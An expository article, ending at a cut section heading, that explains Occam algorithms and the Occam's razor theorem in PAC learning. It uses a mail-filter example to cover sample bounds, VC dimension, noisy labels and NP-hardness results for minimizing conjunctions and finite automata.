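# Occam algorithms: why nearly smallest hypotheses generalize, and whether they still exclude unwanted behavior

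## Learning a rule from examples: error, size and unwanted behavior

An Occam algorithm is a learning procedure that finds a rule that fits all of its data and is not much larger than the smallest such rule. It is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, which Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) traces to the theologian William of Occam. Occam algorithms are studied in computational learning theory, a branch of computer science that asks which rules efficient algorithms can learn.

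### The PAC setting

A mail filter decides which incoming messages to block. It represents each message with n yes-or-no features, such as whether the sender is unknown, whether the text contains a link, and whether there is an attachment. Each message is then a string of n bits, and each of the 2^n possible strings is an *instance*. The *target* is the true rule, which labels every instance "block" or "deliver". Suppose the target is "block if the sender is unknown and the message contains a link". A rule of this form, a list of conditions that must all hold, is a *conjunction*. Its conditions are *literals*, each a feature or its negation. Since each feature can appear plain, appear negated or be left out, n features allow 3^n different conjunctions.

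The learner receives a *sample* of m messages with their correct labels. Each message is drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which represents the mail that arrives, with some kinds of message common and others very rare. The learner has access to D and the target only through the sample, from which it computes a *hypothesis*, its own rule for labeling messages. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it correctly labels every example in the sample. Its *error* is the probability that it mislabels a new message drawn from D.

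For conjunctions, a consistent hypothesis is easy to find with the elimination procedure that Servedio (2025) describes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The procedure starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which no message can satisfy because it requires every feature to be both present and absent. For each blocked message in the sample, the procedure removes every literal that is false of that message. The remaining literals form the hypothesis. The procedure never removes a literal of the target, because every blocked message satisfies all of those. The hypothesis therefore contains the whole target, possibly with extra literals, so its only possible error is to deliver a message that it should have blocked.

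The usual standard for how good a hypothesis must be is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In its modern form, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with error at most ε, for every target in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. As Servedio explains, some error has to be acceptable because the learner may have to see every possible instance to rule out very rare "corner cases". Some chance of failure has to be acceptable too, because the sample may be unrepresentative through bad luck. If every message in it happens to be a newsletter from a known sender, no method can work out from it how to treat links from strangers.

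PAC learning also requires that the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of n, 1/ε, 1/δ and, where targets vary in size, the target's size. With 30 features there are about 200 trillion conjunctions, so trying them one by one is impractical. Elimination makes a single pass through the sample, and a sample on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε messages is enough. The hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate. Otherwise, a learner could output its raw data with instructions to do the hard search whenever a new message came in.

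Valiant's original definition, in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), uses a single parameter h in place of both ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned program misses at most a 1/h share of the positive cases, and in the basic version it never answers yes when it should answer no. The learner draws only positive examples, some of whose features may be undetermined, and can also ask an oracle whether cases of its own choosing are positive. Later researchers mostly used complete examples labeled positive or negative, as we do here.

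PAC learning assumes nothing about the form of D, but it does assume that D stays the same. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Similarly, a filter trained on one company's mail has no guarantee when it is used at another company.

### Size and the language of rules

Kearns and Vazirani point out that a learner can always be consistent with its sample by storing all of it in a table, at n + 1 bits per example, and giving an arbitrary answer (say "deliver") for everything else. The table fits the data perfectly, but nobody would expect it to predict anything. It differs from a conjunction in its size. For 10,000 messages with 30 features, the table takes 310,000 bits, and it grows with every message. A conjunction fits into 60 bits however long the sample gets, because two bits per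 feature are enough to record whether the feature appears plain, negated or not at all.

*Size* is the length in bits of a hypothesis in a fixed representation, or where convenient a count of its literals, gates or states. The representation must be fixed because the same rule can be short in one language and long in another, so "the smallest rule that fits" is defined only relative to a language. Suppose that a filter should block any message that fits at least one of three scam patterns, where each pattern is a conjunction of ten features and no feature occurs in more than one pattern. In a language that joins conjunctions with "or", the rule takes 30 literals. Another language might allow only a list of clauses that must all hold, each made of features joined by "or". A message fits at least one pattern exactly when, for every way of picking one feature from each pattern, it has at least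 one of the three picked features. There are 10 × 10 × 10 ways to pick, so the rule becomes 1,000 clauses with 3,000 literals, and no shorter list of clauses expresses it.

The choice also affects how hard the search is. In complexity theory, a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as coloring a map with three colors so that no neighbors match. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of these checkable problems are equivalent, so either all of them have polynomial-time methods or none do.

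Servedio recounts a result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant that no polynomial-time learner can PAC learn three-pattern rules while also writing its hypotheses as three patterns, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems such as map coloring in polynomial time. A learner that can use the long form avoids this difficulty by treating every possible clause of up to three literals as a new feature and running the elimination procedure on those features. Learners commonly trade brevity for speed in this way because, as Kearns and Vazirani note, computing the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is often computationally hard.

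### Accuracy, cost and behavior

Someone who commissions a mail filter may care about its accuracy, meaning few errors on new messages from D. They may care about its length, number of gates or running time. Or they may care that it never does some particular thing, such as letting through a link from a stranger. A filter can have one of these properties without the others, though people tend to group them together as "a good simple rule". The rule "deliver everything" needs almost no code or computation and may be badly wrong. A filter that computes the correct answer three times and takes a vote uses about three times the gates or running time it needs, and is exactly as accurate as one that computes the answer once.

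The gap between accuracy and behavior is less obvious, but a filter with only three features can show it. Rule A is the target from before, "unknown sender and link". Rule B is "unknown sender and link and no attachment". The learner sees the first three messages with their correct labels, but not the fourth.

| Message | Unknown sender | Link | Attachment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
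| 1 (seen) | yes | yes | no | block | block |
| 2 (seen) | yes | no | no | deliver | deliver |
| 3 (seen) | no | yes | no | deliver | deliver |
| 4 (not seen) | yes | yes | yes | block | deliver |

Of the 27 conjunctions over three features, only A and B are consistent with this sample. Message 1 limits the possible literals to "unknown sender", "link" and "no attachment". Message 2 makes "link" necessary, and message 3 makes "unknown sender" necessary. The sample doesn't determine whether the rule should include "no attachment". The elimination procedure keeps every literal that the sample doesn't rule out, so it outputs rule B.

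By the PAC standard, whether B is a bad hypothesis depends only on how often messages like the fourth arrive. If they make up one in a thousand, the error of B is 0.001, which is within an ε of 0.01. Even a sample of 1,000 messages has about a 37% chance of containing no such message. Valiant illustrates the same point with an urn of marbles. If the marbles come in S types, then 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to give, with probability above 1 − 1/h, a sample that represents all but a 1/h share of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that is fewer than 3,000 draws, whatever the proportions, but the missing one percent can be a whole type, or several. Valiant also remarks that a polynomial number of arbitrary positive examples cannot reliably determine even a single conjunction, which is why the definition requires only an approximate one.

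The person who wanted no links from strangers has a different complaint, that B delivers *every* message of the fourth kind. The low frequency of these messages under D doesn't help much if a single one can do serious damage. They may also become more common. A scammer who discovers the gap can add an attachment to every message, which changes D, and the PAC guarantee covers only the old D.

Here, a *behavior* is any property that a hypothesis either has or lacks. Some behaviors appear in the labels, like the gap for attachments. Others appear only in how the hypothesis computes those labels. For example, a filter might look up the time of day for every message and then ignore the result. Testing the filter's labels would not reveal this lookup, but counting its gates might.

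Four more terms help relate a hypothesis's size to its behavior. A *minimum consistent hypothesis* is a smallest hypothesis that fits the whole sample. *Slack* is how much larger than this minimum a learner's output may be, measured in bits or literals or as a multiple of the minimum. *Overhead* is the extra size or running time that a behavior adds to a hypothesis. *Exclusion* is a guarantee that no hypothesis the learner may output has a given behavior, which is stricter than the behavior being improbable or absent from one particular output.

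In the table, rule A is the minimum consistent hypothesis, with two literals, and the gap for attachments has an overhead of one literal. A learner with no slack must output A and so excludes the gap, but with one literal of slack it may output B, so the gap is no longer excluded.

The example makes the smallest rule look somewhat better than it should, because the sample is informative. If the learner had seen only message 1 and one harmless message from a known sender, with an attachment and no link, then "block anything without an attachment" would be consistent with both and, with a single literal, would tie for smallest. That rule would also deliver message 4. So even a learner that always chooses a smallest rule needs the right data to exclude unwanted behavior.

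Overhead also depends on the language used to write the rules. If the filter's language had a built-in feature "bare link", meaning a link in a message without an attachment, rule B would shrink to "unknown sender and bare link". It would then have two literals, the same as A, so the gap would add nothing to the rule's size. Any argument that an unwanted behavior takes too many literals to appear in a small hypothesis therefore applies to a particular representation, and someone has to check that the behavior really does take that many there.

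In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that a polynomial-time method for finding nearly minimum consistent hypotheses is enough for PAC learning. Accurate learning therefore doesn't require finding an exact minimum, which is often hard. But some people value smallness for another reason. They hope that a smallest solution, such as a circuit with the fewest gates for its task, has no room for machinery that the task did not require. The question is whether a nearly smallest solution would also exclude such machinery.

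## The Occam's razor theorem and its proof

### How small is "nearly smallest"?

The abstract of *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) refers to a "nearly minimum hypothesis". In the paper's formal definition, "nearly" has a loose meaning. According to the restatement in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025), an Occam algorithm takes m correctly labeled examples of a target and outputs a hypothesis consistent with them, in time polynomial in the length of the sample. The size of the hypothesis is at most a fixed power of the target's size, multiplied by m raised to an exponent below 1.

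Kearns and Vazirani use a slightly broader definition in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. They fix two constants, α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1, and require the hypothesis h to satisfy

size(h) ≤ (n · size(c))^α · m^β

where n is the length of an instance and size(c) is the length of the shortest representation of the target c in the learner's own hypothesis language. That language may differ from the one that defines the class of targets, so the definition also covers a learner that writes three scam patterns in the long form. The letters vary between papers, and many authors write α for the exponent on m, which is β here.

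The constant α lets the hypothesis be larger than the target by an amount that doesn't depend on the sample size, and β lets it also grow with the sample. For a filter with n = 100 features and a target of 100 bits, a learner that finds a minimum consistent hypothesis outputs at most 100 bits, because the target is consistent. With α = 1 and β = 0, the limit rises to 10,000 bits, a hundred times the size of the target. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, it becomes 10,000·√m bits, which for a million examples is ten million bits, or ten per label. These loose limits help explain why Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, calls these learners "weak approximations" to finding the minimum.

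For large enough samples, though, the limit forces the learner to compress the labels. Suppose two offices hold the same 10,000 messages with 30 features each, but only one office has the labels. That office could send the labels as 10,000 bits, one per message. If it has a consistent conjunction, it can send that instead, in 60 bits, and the other office can work out every label from it. Kearns and Vazirani interpret Occam algorithms this way. Once m is much larger than n and the size of the target, the hypothesis is a compressed form of the labels. In the example with 10,000·√m bits, the limit falls to one bit per label at 100 million examples, and larger samples require compression.

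The definition requires the learner to find a short consistent hypothesis for whatever sample it gets, even one that an opponent picked. It doesn't involve probability or new messages. The theorem connects the definition to prediction by showing that if the sample comes from a distribution D, an efficient Occam algorithm is also an efficient PAC learner.

### The proof

A hypothesis can fit the data and still predict badly. Suppose 2^20 filters (about a million) each label messages by tossing a coin. On a sample of 20 messages, each filter has a 1 in 2^20 chance of getting every label right, so on average one of them does. That filter is consistent with the sample but does no better than chance on new mail. A proof that consistent hypotheses predict well must therefore account for how many hypotheses the learner could have chosen from.

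Let H be the set of all hypotheses that the learner might output when it receives m examples of the target, and let |H| be the number of hypotheses in H. H doesn't depend on which sample the learner gets. A hypothesis is *bad* if its error is greater than ε.

Any single bad hypothesis labels a random message correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The messages are independent, so it labels all m of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, this bound is about 1 in 23,000.

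We can't apply this figure directly to the learner's output, because the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample and may choose exactly the one that got lucky. What we can do is bound the probability that *any* bad hypothesis in H gets lucky. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. This is the *union bound*. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that one or more of them fits the whole sample is at most

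|H| · (1 − ε)^m.

If none of them fits, then every consistent hypothesis in H has error at most ε, including the one that the learner outputs.

It remains to find how large m must be for this probability to be at most δ. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), it is enough that |H| · e^(−εm) ≤ δ. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

This is the cardinality version of the theorem. For conjunctions over 30 features, |H| is 3^30, and with ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives a sample size of 3,757 messages. That many are enough for the elimination procedure, because it always outputs a consistent conjunction.

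The size version follows by counting bit strings. There are 2^B strings of B bits, so if the learner's hypotheses all have B bits, ln |H| is at most B · ln 2. Juba and Basich (2015), in *Lecture 6*, also count all the shorter strings, which raises the total to less than 2^(B+1) and so costs no more than one extra bit would. An Occam algorithm's limit B is (n · size(c))^α · m^β, and the condition becomes

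m ≥ (1/ε) · ((n · size(c))^α · m^β · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

Now m appears on both sides, because a larger sample also permits larger hypotheses. Kearns and Vazirani deal with this by making m at least twice as large as each of the two terms on the right, which makes it at least as large as their sum. For the term with 1/δ, this means m ≥ (2/ε) · ln(1/δ). For the other term, dividing both sides by m^β leaves m^(1−β) on the left, so the condition is

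m ≥ ((2 ln 2) · (n · size(c))^α / ε)^(1/(1−β)).

A sample that meets both conditions is large enough. Because α and β are constants, its size can be polynomial in n, size(c), 1/ε and 1/δ. An efficient Occam algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, m and size(c), so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time, as PAC learning requires. Running time matters only for this requirement, and the accuracy guarantee holds however long the learner takes to find its short hypothesis.

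The sample size depends on size(c), but the learner usually doesn't know how large the target is. Keinath-Esmail cites a theorem by Haussler and colleagues showing that if a class is learnable by an algorithm that receives a bound on the target's size, it is also learnable by one that doesn't. Without the bound, though, an algorithm that requests its own examples may be guaranteed only to *usually* halt.

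### What slack costs

The table shows how quickly the sample grows for the filter with 100 features and a 100-bit target. It gives how many examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% probability (ε = δ = 0.01).

| Limit on the hypothesis | Size limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than the target | 100 bits | about 7,400 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 10,000 bits | about 694,000 |
| α = 1, β = 1/2 | 10,000·√m bits | about 4.8 × 10^11 |

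For the 100-bit limit, ln |H| is 100 · ln 2, or 69.3, and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 7,392 examples. Counting the shorter strings would add about 70. For 10,000 bits, the sum is 6,936, which gives 693,600 examples. When the limit is 10,000·√m bits, m must satisfy 0.01 · m ≥ 6,931 · √m + 4.6, so √m must be at least about 693,000. The simplified formula, which makes m at least twice as large as each term, would give 1.9 × 10^12 examples, four times as many as needed.

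At this ε, each additional bit in a fixed size limit requires ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69, more examples. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 920 examples, whatever the fixed limit. The number of extra examples needed for greater accuracy depends on β. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the sample size by ten with a fixed limit and by a hundred with β = 1/2.

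These sample sizes are sufficient for every distribution and every way of choosing among the consistent hypotheses, so a particular learner on ordinary mail may need far fewer examples. But they show that a learner can compensate for a larger hypothesis with more data. In the last row of the table, the hypothesis may have 6.9 billion bits, 69 million times as many as the target, and the theorem still guarantees an error of at most 1% with 99% probability. For accuracy, then, the smallest hypothesis differs from larger ones only in needing the least data for the same guarantee.

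The proof covers every consistent hypothesis in H, so it also gives no reason to expect one rather than another. A rare fault can survive even a large sample, as the gap for attachments can. If a filter's only mistake is to deliver a scam that makes up one message in ten million, it has about a 93% chance of fitting all 694,000 examples.

### Why β must stay below 1

The lookup table that stores the whole sample takes n + 1 bits per example, which corresponds to β = 1. If we put (n + 1) · m into the sample condition as the number of bits, we get

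ε · m ≥ (n + 1) · m · ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

With 30 features and ε = 0.01, the left side is 0.01 · m and the right side is more than 21 · m, so no sample is large enough. Each new example makes the table longer, which raises the right side by more than the extra example raises the left.

The failed condition only shows that the proof doesn't apply to the table, but the table also predicts badly. Suppose all 2^30 possible messages are equally likely and the target is "block if the sender is unknown and the message contains a link", which blocks a quarter of them. A table of a million messages covers less than 0.1% of the possibilities and delivers everything else, so its error is almost 25%.

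A learner whose hypotheses grow in proportion to m, but much more slowly than the table, can meet the sample condition for a particular ε. The condition requires fewer than ε / ln 2 bits of hypothesis per example, with a small margin for δ. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.0144 bits per example, so a learner that uses one bit for every hundred examples meets the condition from about 1,500 examples on. At ε = 0.001 the limit drops to 0.00144 bits per example, and the same learner never meets the condition. PAC learning requires success for every ε, however small, so the number of bits per example has to shrink toward zero as the sample grows. A size limit proportional to m^β ensures this for any β below 1.

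However, it may shrink very slowly. Kearns and Vazirani point out that the exponent 1/(1 − β) tends to infinity as β approaches 1, which fits the intuition that a hypothesis nearly as long as the data has little predictive power. The sample size is still polynomial in the technical sense, but it can be too large for anyone to collect. For the filter with 100 features and a limit of 10,000 · m^β bits, β = 3/4 requires about 2.3 × 10^23 examples, and β = 0.9 requires about 2.6 × 10^58, although only about 1.3 × 10^30 different messages exist.

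### Extensions of the theorem

Counting bit strings fails when a hypothesis contains real numbers. If a filter blocks messages whose length falls within certain ranges, and length can be any real number, there are infinitely many hypotheses even with a single range. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues replaced the count with a measure that can be finite for infinite classes, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Single ranges can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points in all eight, because no range includes the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, and for rules with up to s ranges it is 2s.

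The 1989 definition limits the VC dimension of the set of all hypotheses that the learner might output for a given target size and sample size m. This dimension may be at most a polynomial in the target's size times m^β, with β below 1. A class of |H| hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most log2 |H|, so a learner that satisfies the limit on bits also satisfies this one.

There are no longer finitely many bad hypotheses, so the proof can't simply add up their chances of fitting the sample. It therefore uses a second sample of m messages that the learner never sees. A bad hypothesis that fits the first sample perfectly will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. But the messages are all independent draws from D, so every way of dividing the 2m messages into two halves is equally likely. If the hypothesis makes k mistakes in total, the chance that all k fall in the second half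 is at most 2^(−k). Hypotheses that assign the same labels to all 2m messages count as one, so there are at most Π(2m) to consider, where Π(2m) is the largest number of different labelings the class can produce on 2m points. Blumer and colleagues conclude that the probability that some bad hypothesis fits the learner's sample perfectly is at most 2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2). For a class of VC dimension d, Π(2m) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d, so the bound goes to zero as m grows.

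For rules with three ranges and ε = δ = 0.01, their sample bound is about 50,000 examples. A simple learner that can use this bound sorts the messages by length and puts one range around each unbroken run of blocked messages, which gives the smallest possible number of ranges. For rules made of rectangles in the plane, finding the smallest number is NP-hard, but "simpler rather than simplest" hypotheses, as they put it, are enough.

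The VC dimension can also improve the bound for finite classes. For example, suppose a filter gives each of n yes-or-no features a weight and blocks a message when the weights of its features add up to more than some threshold. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) different filters like this, so the bound based on counting them requires a sample that grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, so with ε and δ fixed, a sample proportional to n is enough.

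Another weakness of measuring size in bits is that some languages waste bits. Suppose every filter must begin with the same 9,900-bit legal notice, followed by 100 bits that determine what it does. The size version treats these as 10,000-bit hypotheses and gives a bound of 694,000 examples, although there are only 2^100 filters and 7,392 examples are enough. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, avoid this by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The notice then adds very little to each filter's size, because a short program can supply it to every filter.

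They also let this program use the target as an input. This is allowed even though the learner doesn't know the target, because we use the program only to count hypotheses. The union bound applies to one fixed target at a time, so we only need to count the hypotheses the learner might output for *that* target. The elimination procedure's output, for example, always contains every literal of the target. If the target has 20 literals over 30 features, only the other 10 features are in doubt, which leaves 3^10 possible outputs (plus the starting conjunction, if the sample contains no blocked message). About 1,560 examples are then enough, compared with 3,757 when we count all 3^30 conjunctions. Many people had believed that a more sophisticated greedy method by Haussler was always better than elimination, but Li and colleagues found that elimination often has a better sample bound. Haussler's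 method still has the better bound when the target is short.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate the exact bound for an arbitrary learner. People instead prove an upper limit on the complexity of the learner's outputs, as in the count of 3^10. Li and colleagues describe the ordinary length-based theorem as one computable approximation of their version.

All of these versions assume correct labels. If someone mislabels a few messages, the sample may contain the same message with both labels, which no hypothesis can fit. Sakakibara (1990), in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, adapted the definition to a model in which each label is independently reversed with probability η < 1/2. The learner then has to find a hypothesis that is short, in the same sense as before, and disagrees with only a limited share of the labels.

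The limit is easiest to see when the learner knows η. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, so the target disagrees with about 10% of them. A hypothesis with an error of 1% disagrees with about 10.8%, because it disagrees with a label whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Sakakibara's limit is halfway between these two rates, at 10.4%. In a large enough sample, the target almost certainly stays below this limit and, by the union bound, all short hypotheses with errors above 1% almost certainly exceed it.

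Noisy labels require a much larger sample, because a single mistake no longer eliminates a hypothesis. With 10% noise, the learner has to distinguish a correct hypothesis, which disagrees with about 10% of the labels, from one with 1% error, which disagrees with about 10.8%. For a fixed size limit, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. With a 100-bit limit, 10% noise and ε = δ = 0.01, the learner needs about 2.3 million examples, roughly 300 times as many as with clean labels.

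### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Although the theorem holds for every distribution D, its proof depends on how the examples arise and on what is settled before they arrive.

The examples must be independent so that we can multiply the probabilities to get (1 − ε)^m. Suppose a mass mailing fills the sample with 7,392 copies of one newsletter. A filter that mislabels 1% of all mail has a 99% chance of being right about that newsletter, and if it is, it passes all 7,392 tests, so the sample provides no more evidence than a single example. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that most of learning theory relies on independent draws from one distribution, and that the effect of relaxing this assumption is often hard to assess.

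As in all PAC learning, new messages must also come from the same distribution D as the sample. A shorter hypothesis or a larger sample doesn't relax this condition, because the proof bounds the probability of a mistake only under D.

Finally, the representation must be fixed before the sample is seen. Otherwise, someone could design a language in which the whole lookup table has the one-bit name "1", making it a smallest consistent hypothesis. But H must include every hypothesis the learner might output on any sample, and a learner that invents a new language for each sample might output any table. Giving each table a short name after seeing the data doesn't reduce the number of tables, so it doesn't improve the union bound.

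## How close to the minimum an efficient learner can get

Finding a minimum consistent hypothesis is NP-hard for many classes of rules, so the definition of an Occam algorithm allows hypotheses larger than the minimum. How much larger they must be for an efficient learner to find them varies greatly between classes. For short conjunctions, a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size is enough. For finite automata, no fixed power of the minimum size is enough unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-hard problems such as map coloring have polynomial-time methods.

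### Short conjunctions

Suppose a filter has 100 features and the target is a conjunction of five literals. The elimination procedure may still output a conjunction of dozens of literals. Kearns and Vazirani's *Occam's Razor* describes a second stage that shortens this output, using the delivered messages that elimination ignores.

Every literal that survives elimination is true of all the blocked messages in the sample, so dropping some of the survivors causes no mistakes on those messages. It can cause mistakes on the delivered messages, because a conjunction delivers a message only if at least one of its literals is false of that message. A literal *covers* a delivered message if it is false of it. A set of surviving literals therefore forms a consistent conjunction exactly when together they cover every delivered message in the sample.

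Finding the smallest such set is an instance of *set cover*, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every item on a list. Conversely, any set cover problem can be turned into a mail sample. Each item becomes a delivered message, and each set becomes a feature absent from exactly the messages for that set's items. Adding one blocked message that has every feature rules out negated literals. The features in a shortest consistent conjunction then correspond to a smallest cover, so finding such a conjunction is also NP-hard.

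At each step, the greedy method adds the surviving literal that covers the most delivered messages not yet covered, and it stops when every delivered message is covered. It doesn't look for the smallest cover.

To see how many steps this takes, let k be the number of literals in the target and m the number of examples. All k target literals survive elimination, and together they cover every delivered message. Whatever messages are still uncovered at some step, at least one target literal must therefore cover at least a 1/k share of them. The greedy choice covers at least as many, so each step leaves at most a (1 − 1/k) share of what was there before. After i steps, the number of uncovered messages is at most

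m · (1 − 1/k)^i ≤ m · e^(−i/k).

Once i exceeds k · ln m, this number is below 1, and since it is a count of messages, it must be zero. The greedy method therefore outputs at most about k · ln m literals.

For a target with five literals and 10,000 examples, 5 · ln 10,000 is 46.05, so the limit is 47 literals. A hypothesis of that length would contain at least 42 literals that the target does not. The formula slightly overstates the limit. If we start with 10,000 examples and repeatedly take four fifths, rounding down, we reach zero after 37 steps. A hypothesis with 37 literals would still contain at least 32 extra ones.

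A smaller example shows that the greedy method can behave this way. The target is "unknown sender and link". The sample has 14 delivered messages, seven from known senders with a link and seven from unknown senders without one. By coincidence, every blocked message in the sample also mentions money, has an exclamation mark and arrived at night, so those three literals also survive elimination. The table shows how many uncovered messages each literal covers at each step.

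| Literal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown sender | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| link | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| mentions money | **8** | chosen | chosen |
| exclamation mark | 4 | **4** | chosen |
| arrived at night | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The greedy method outputs "mentions money and exclamation mark and arrived at night". This rule fits the whole sample and is only one literal longer than the target, but shares no literals with it. The same can happen with larger samples, where the greedy method can add one more misleading literal each time the sample roughly doubles. With 8,190 delivered messages, it can output 12 literals when two are enough.

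Each extra condition exempts some unseen messages from the filter, like the gap for attachments in rule B. The example filter delivers a stranger's link if it arrives at noon. Unlike elimination, the greedy method can also drop literals of the target, so its filter may block harmless mail, such as a colleague's late-night message that mentions expenses and contains an exclamation mark.

In return for this slack, the sample bound grows only logarithmically with the number of features, whereas the ordinary bound for elimination grows in proportion to it. Kearns and Vazirani also sketch a variant that stops once the hypothesis is wrong on fewer than εm/2 of the delivered messages. It uses only about k · ln(2/ε) literals, which is 27 for k = 5 and ε = 0.01, regardless of the sample size. But the hypothesis is then no longer consistent with the sample, and with 10,000 examples it may wrongly block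 up to 49 messages that the learner has already seen.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can improve on the greedy method's logarithmic guarantee by more than a constant factor. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, cite a result that approximating set cover to within a factor of c · log n is NP-hard, where c is a constant and n is the size of the input. By the translation above, the same limit applies to finding the shortest consistent conjunction.

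For very short targets, however, a learner can find the minimum by exhaustive search. After one blocked message, at most one literal per feature remains. With 100 features, there are about 79 million ways to choose up to five of these literals, and a computer can try them all. For a target with 20 literals, there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20, which is too many to try. The logarithmic slack matters for targets too long to search this way.

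### Finite automata

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) reads a string one symbol at a time. It is in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol moves it to a state that depends only on the symbol and the current state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. For example, a DFA with two states can accept exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. The size of an automaton is its number of states.

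A sample here consists of strings labeled "accept" or "reject". It is easy to build a consistent automaton as a tree with one state for each prefix of each string in the sample, but this tree grows with the data, like the lookup table for mail. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. In 1987, Ming Li and Umesh Vazirani showed that even finding one within a factor of 9/8 of the smallest size is NP-hard.

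Pitt and Warmuth proved a far stronger result in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993). If P ≠ NP, then for every constant k, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton with fewer than opt^k states, where opt is the number of states in the smallest one. This holds even when the strings use only two symbols. A more permissive language made three-pattern rules feasible to learn, but a learner can't avoid this limit by writing its hypothesis as a regular expression or as a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and is sometimes much smaller than any equivalent DFA.

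Exam timetabling shows where the difficulty comes from. Two exams clash if they share a student, and clashing exams need different time slots. Finding the fewest slots is NP-hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) describes how Zhang turned such problems into samples for automata in 2020. Each exam and each clashing pair has its own symbol. The sample accepts the empty string and rejects every string that consists of a single exam symbol. For each clash, it accepts the first exam's symbol followed by the clash symbol and rejects the second exam's symbol followed by the same clash symbol.

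An automaton that reached the same state after reading either of two clashing exams would give the same answer for both after the clash symbol. A consistent automaton must therefore reach different states, and those states can serve as time slots. Conversely, any timetable with K slots gives a consistent automaton with K + 1 states. Finding the smallest automaton thus means finding the shortest timetable.

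Dumitru and colleagues encode the symbols in binary and put a long run of L zeros between each exam and clash. The automaton has to count these zeros, so each slot needs its own chain of about L states. K slots are enough exactly when some consistent automaton has fewer than (K + 1) · L states. An automaton close to the minimum would therefore give a timetable close to the shortest, and approximating the shortest timetable is also NP-hard.

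Their samples are *prefix-closed*, so the learner sees the correct label after every symbol of a string, not just at the end. An engineer who watches a machine's output as it runs has data like this. Dumitru and colleagues conclude that even with this extra information, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum within a polynomial ratio, unless P = NP. Their argument directly supports this only for small powers, because giving each of n exams its own slot already comes within a factor of n of the shortest timetable. They also prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard when the sample comes from a single run, but leave open whether a good approximation is possible in that case.

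We can also measure slack against the size of the sample, N, which is the total number of bits in its strings. The tree of prefixes is never more than about N times the minimum. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, proved that doing much better is NP-hard. For every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that have a consistent DFA of N^ε states from samples where every consistent DFA has at least N^(1−ε) states. With N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, these sizes are about 4 and 250,000 states.

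If P ≠ NP, this gap also means that no efficient learner that outputs DFAs can meet even the loose size limits in the definition of an Occam algorithm. Suppose one did, with constants α and β. On a sample with a consistent automaton of N^ε states, its output would have at most about N^(αε + β) states, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since β is below 1, we can choose ε small enough to make this less than N^(1−ε). We could then use the size of the output to tell the two kinds of sample apart, but telling them apart is NP-hard.

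These results apply to the worst samples. Dumitru and colleagues cite several polynomial-time algorithms that find a smallest automaton when the sample contains strings characteristic of the target. But someone who doesn't know the target usually can't tell whether the sample contains such strings.

### Fitting a sample or shrinking a known rule

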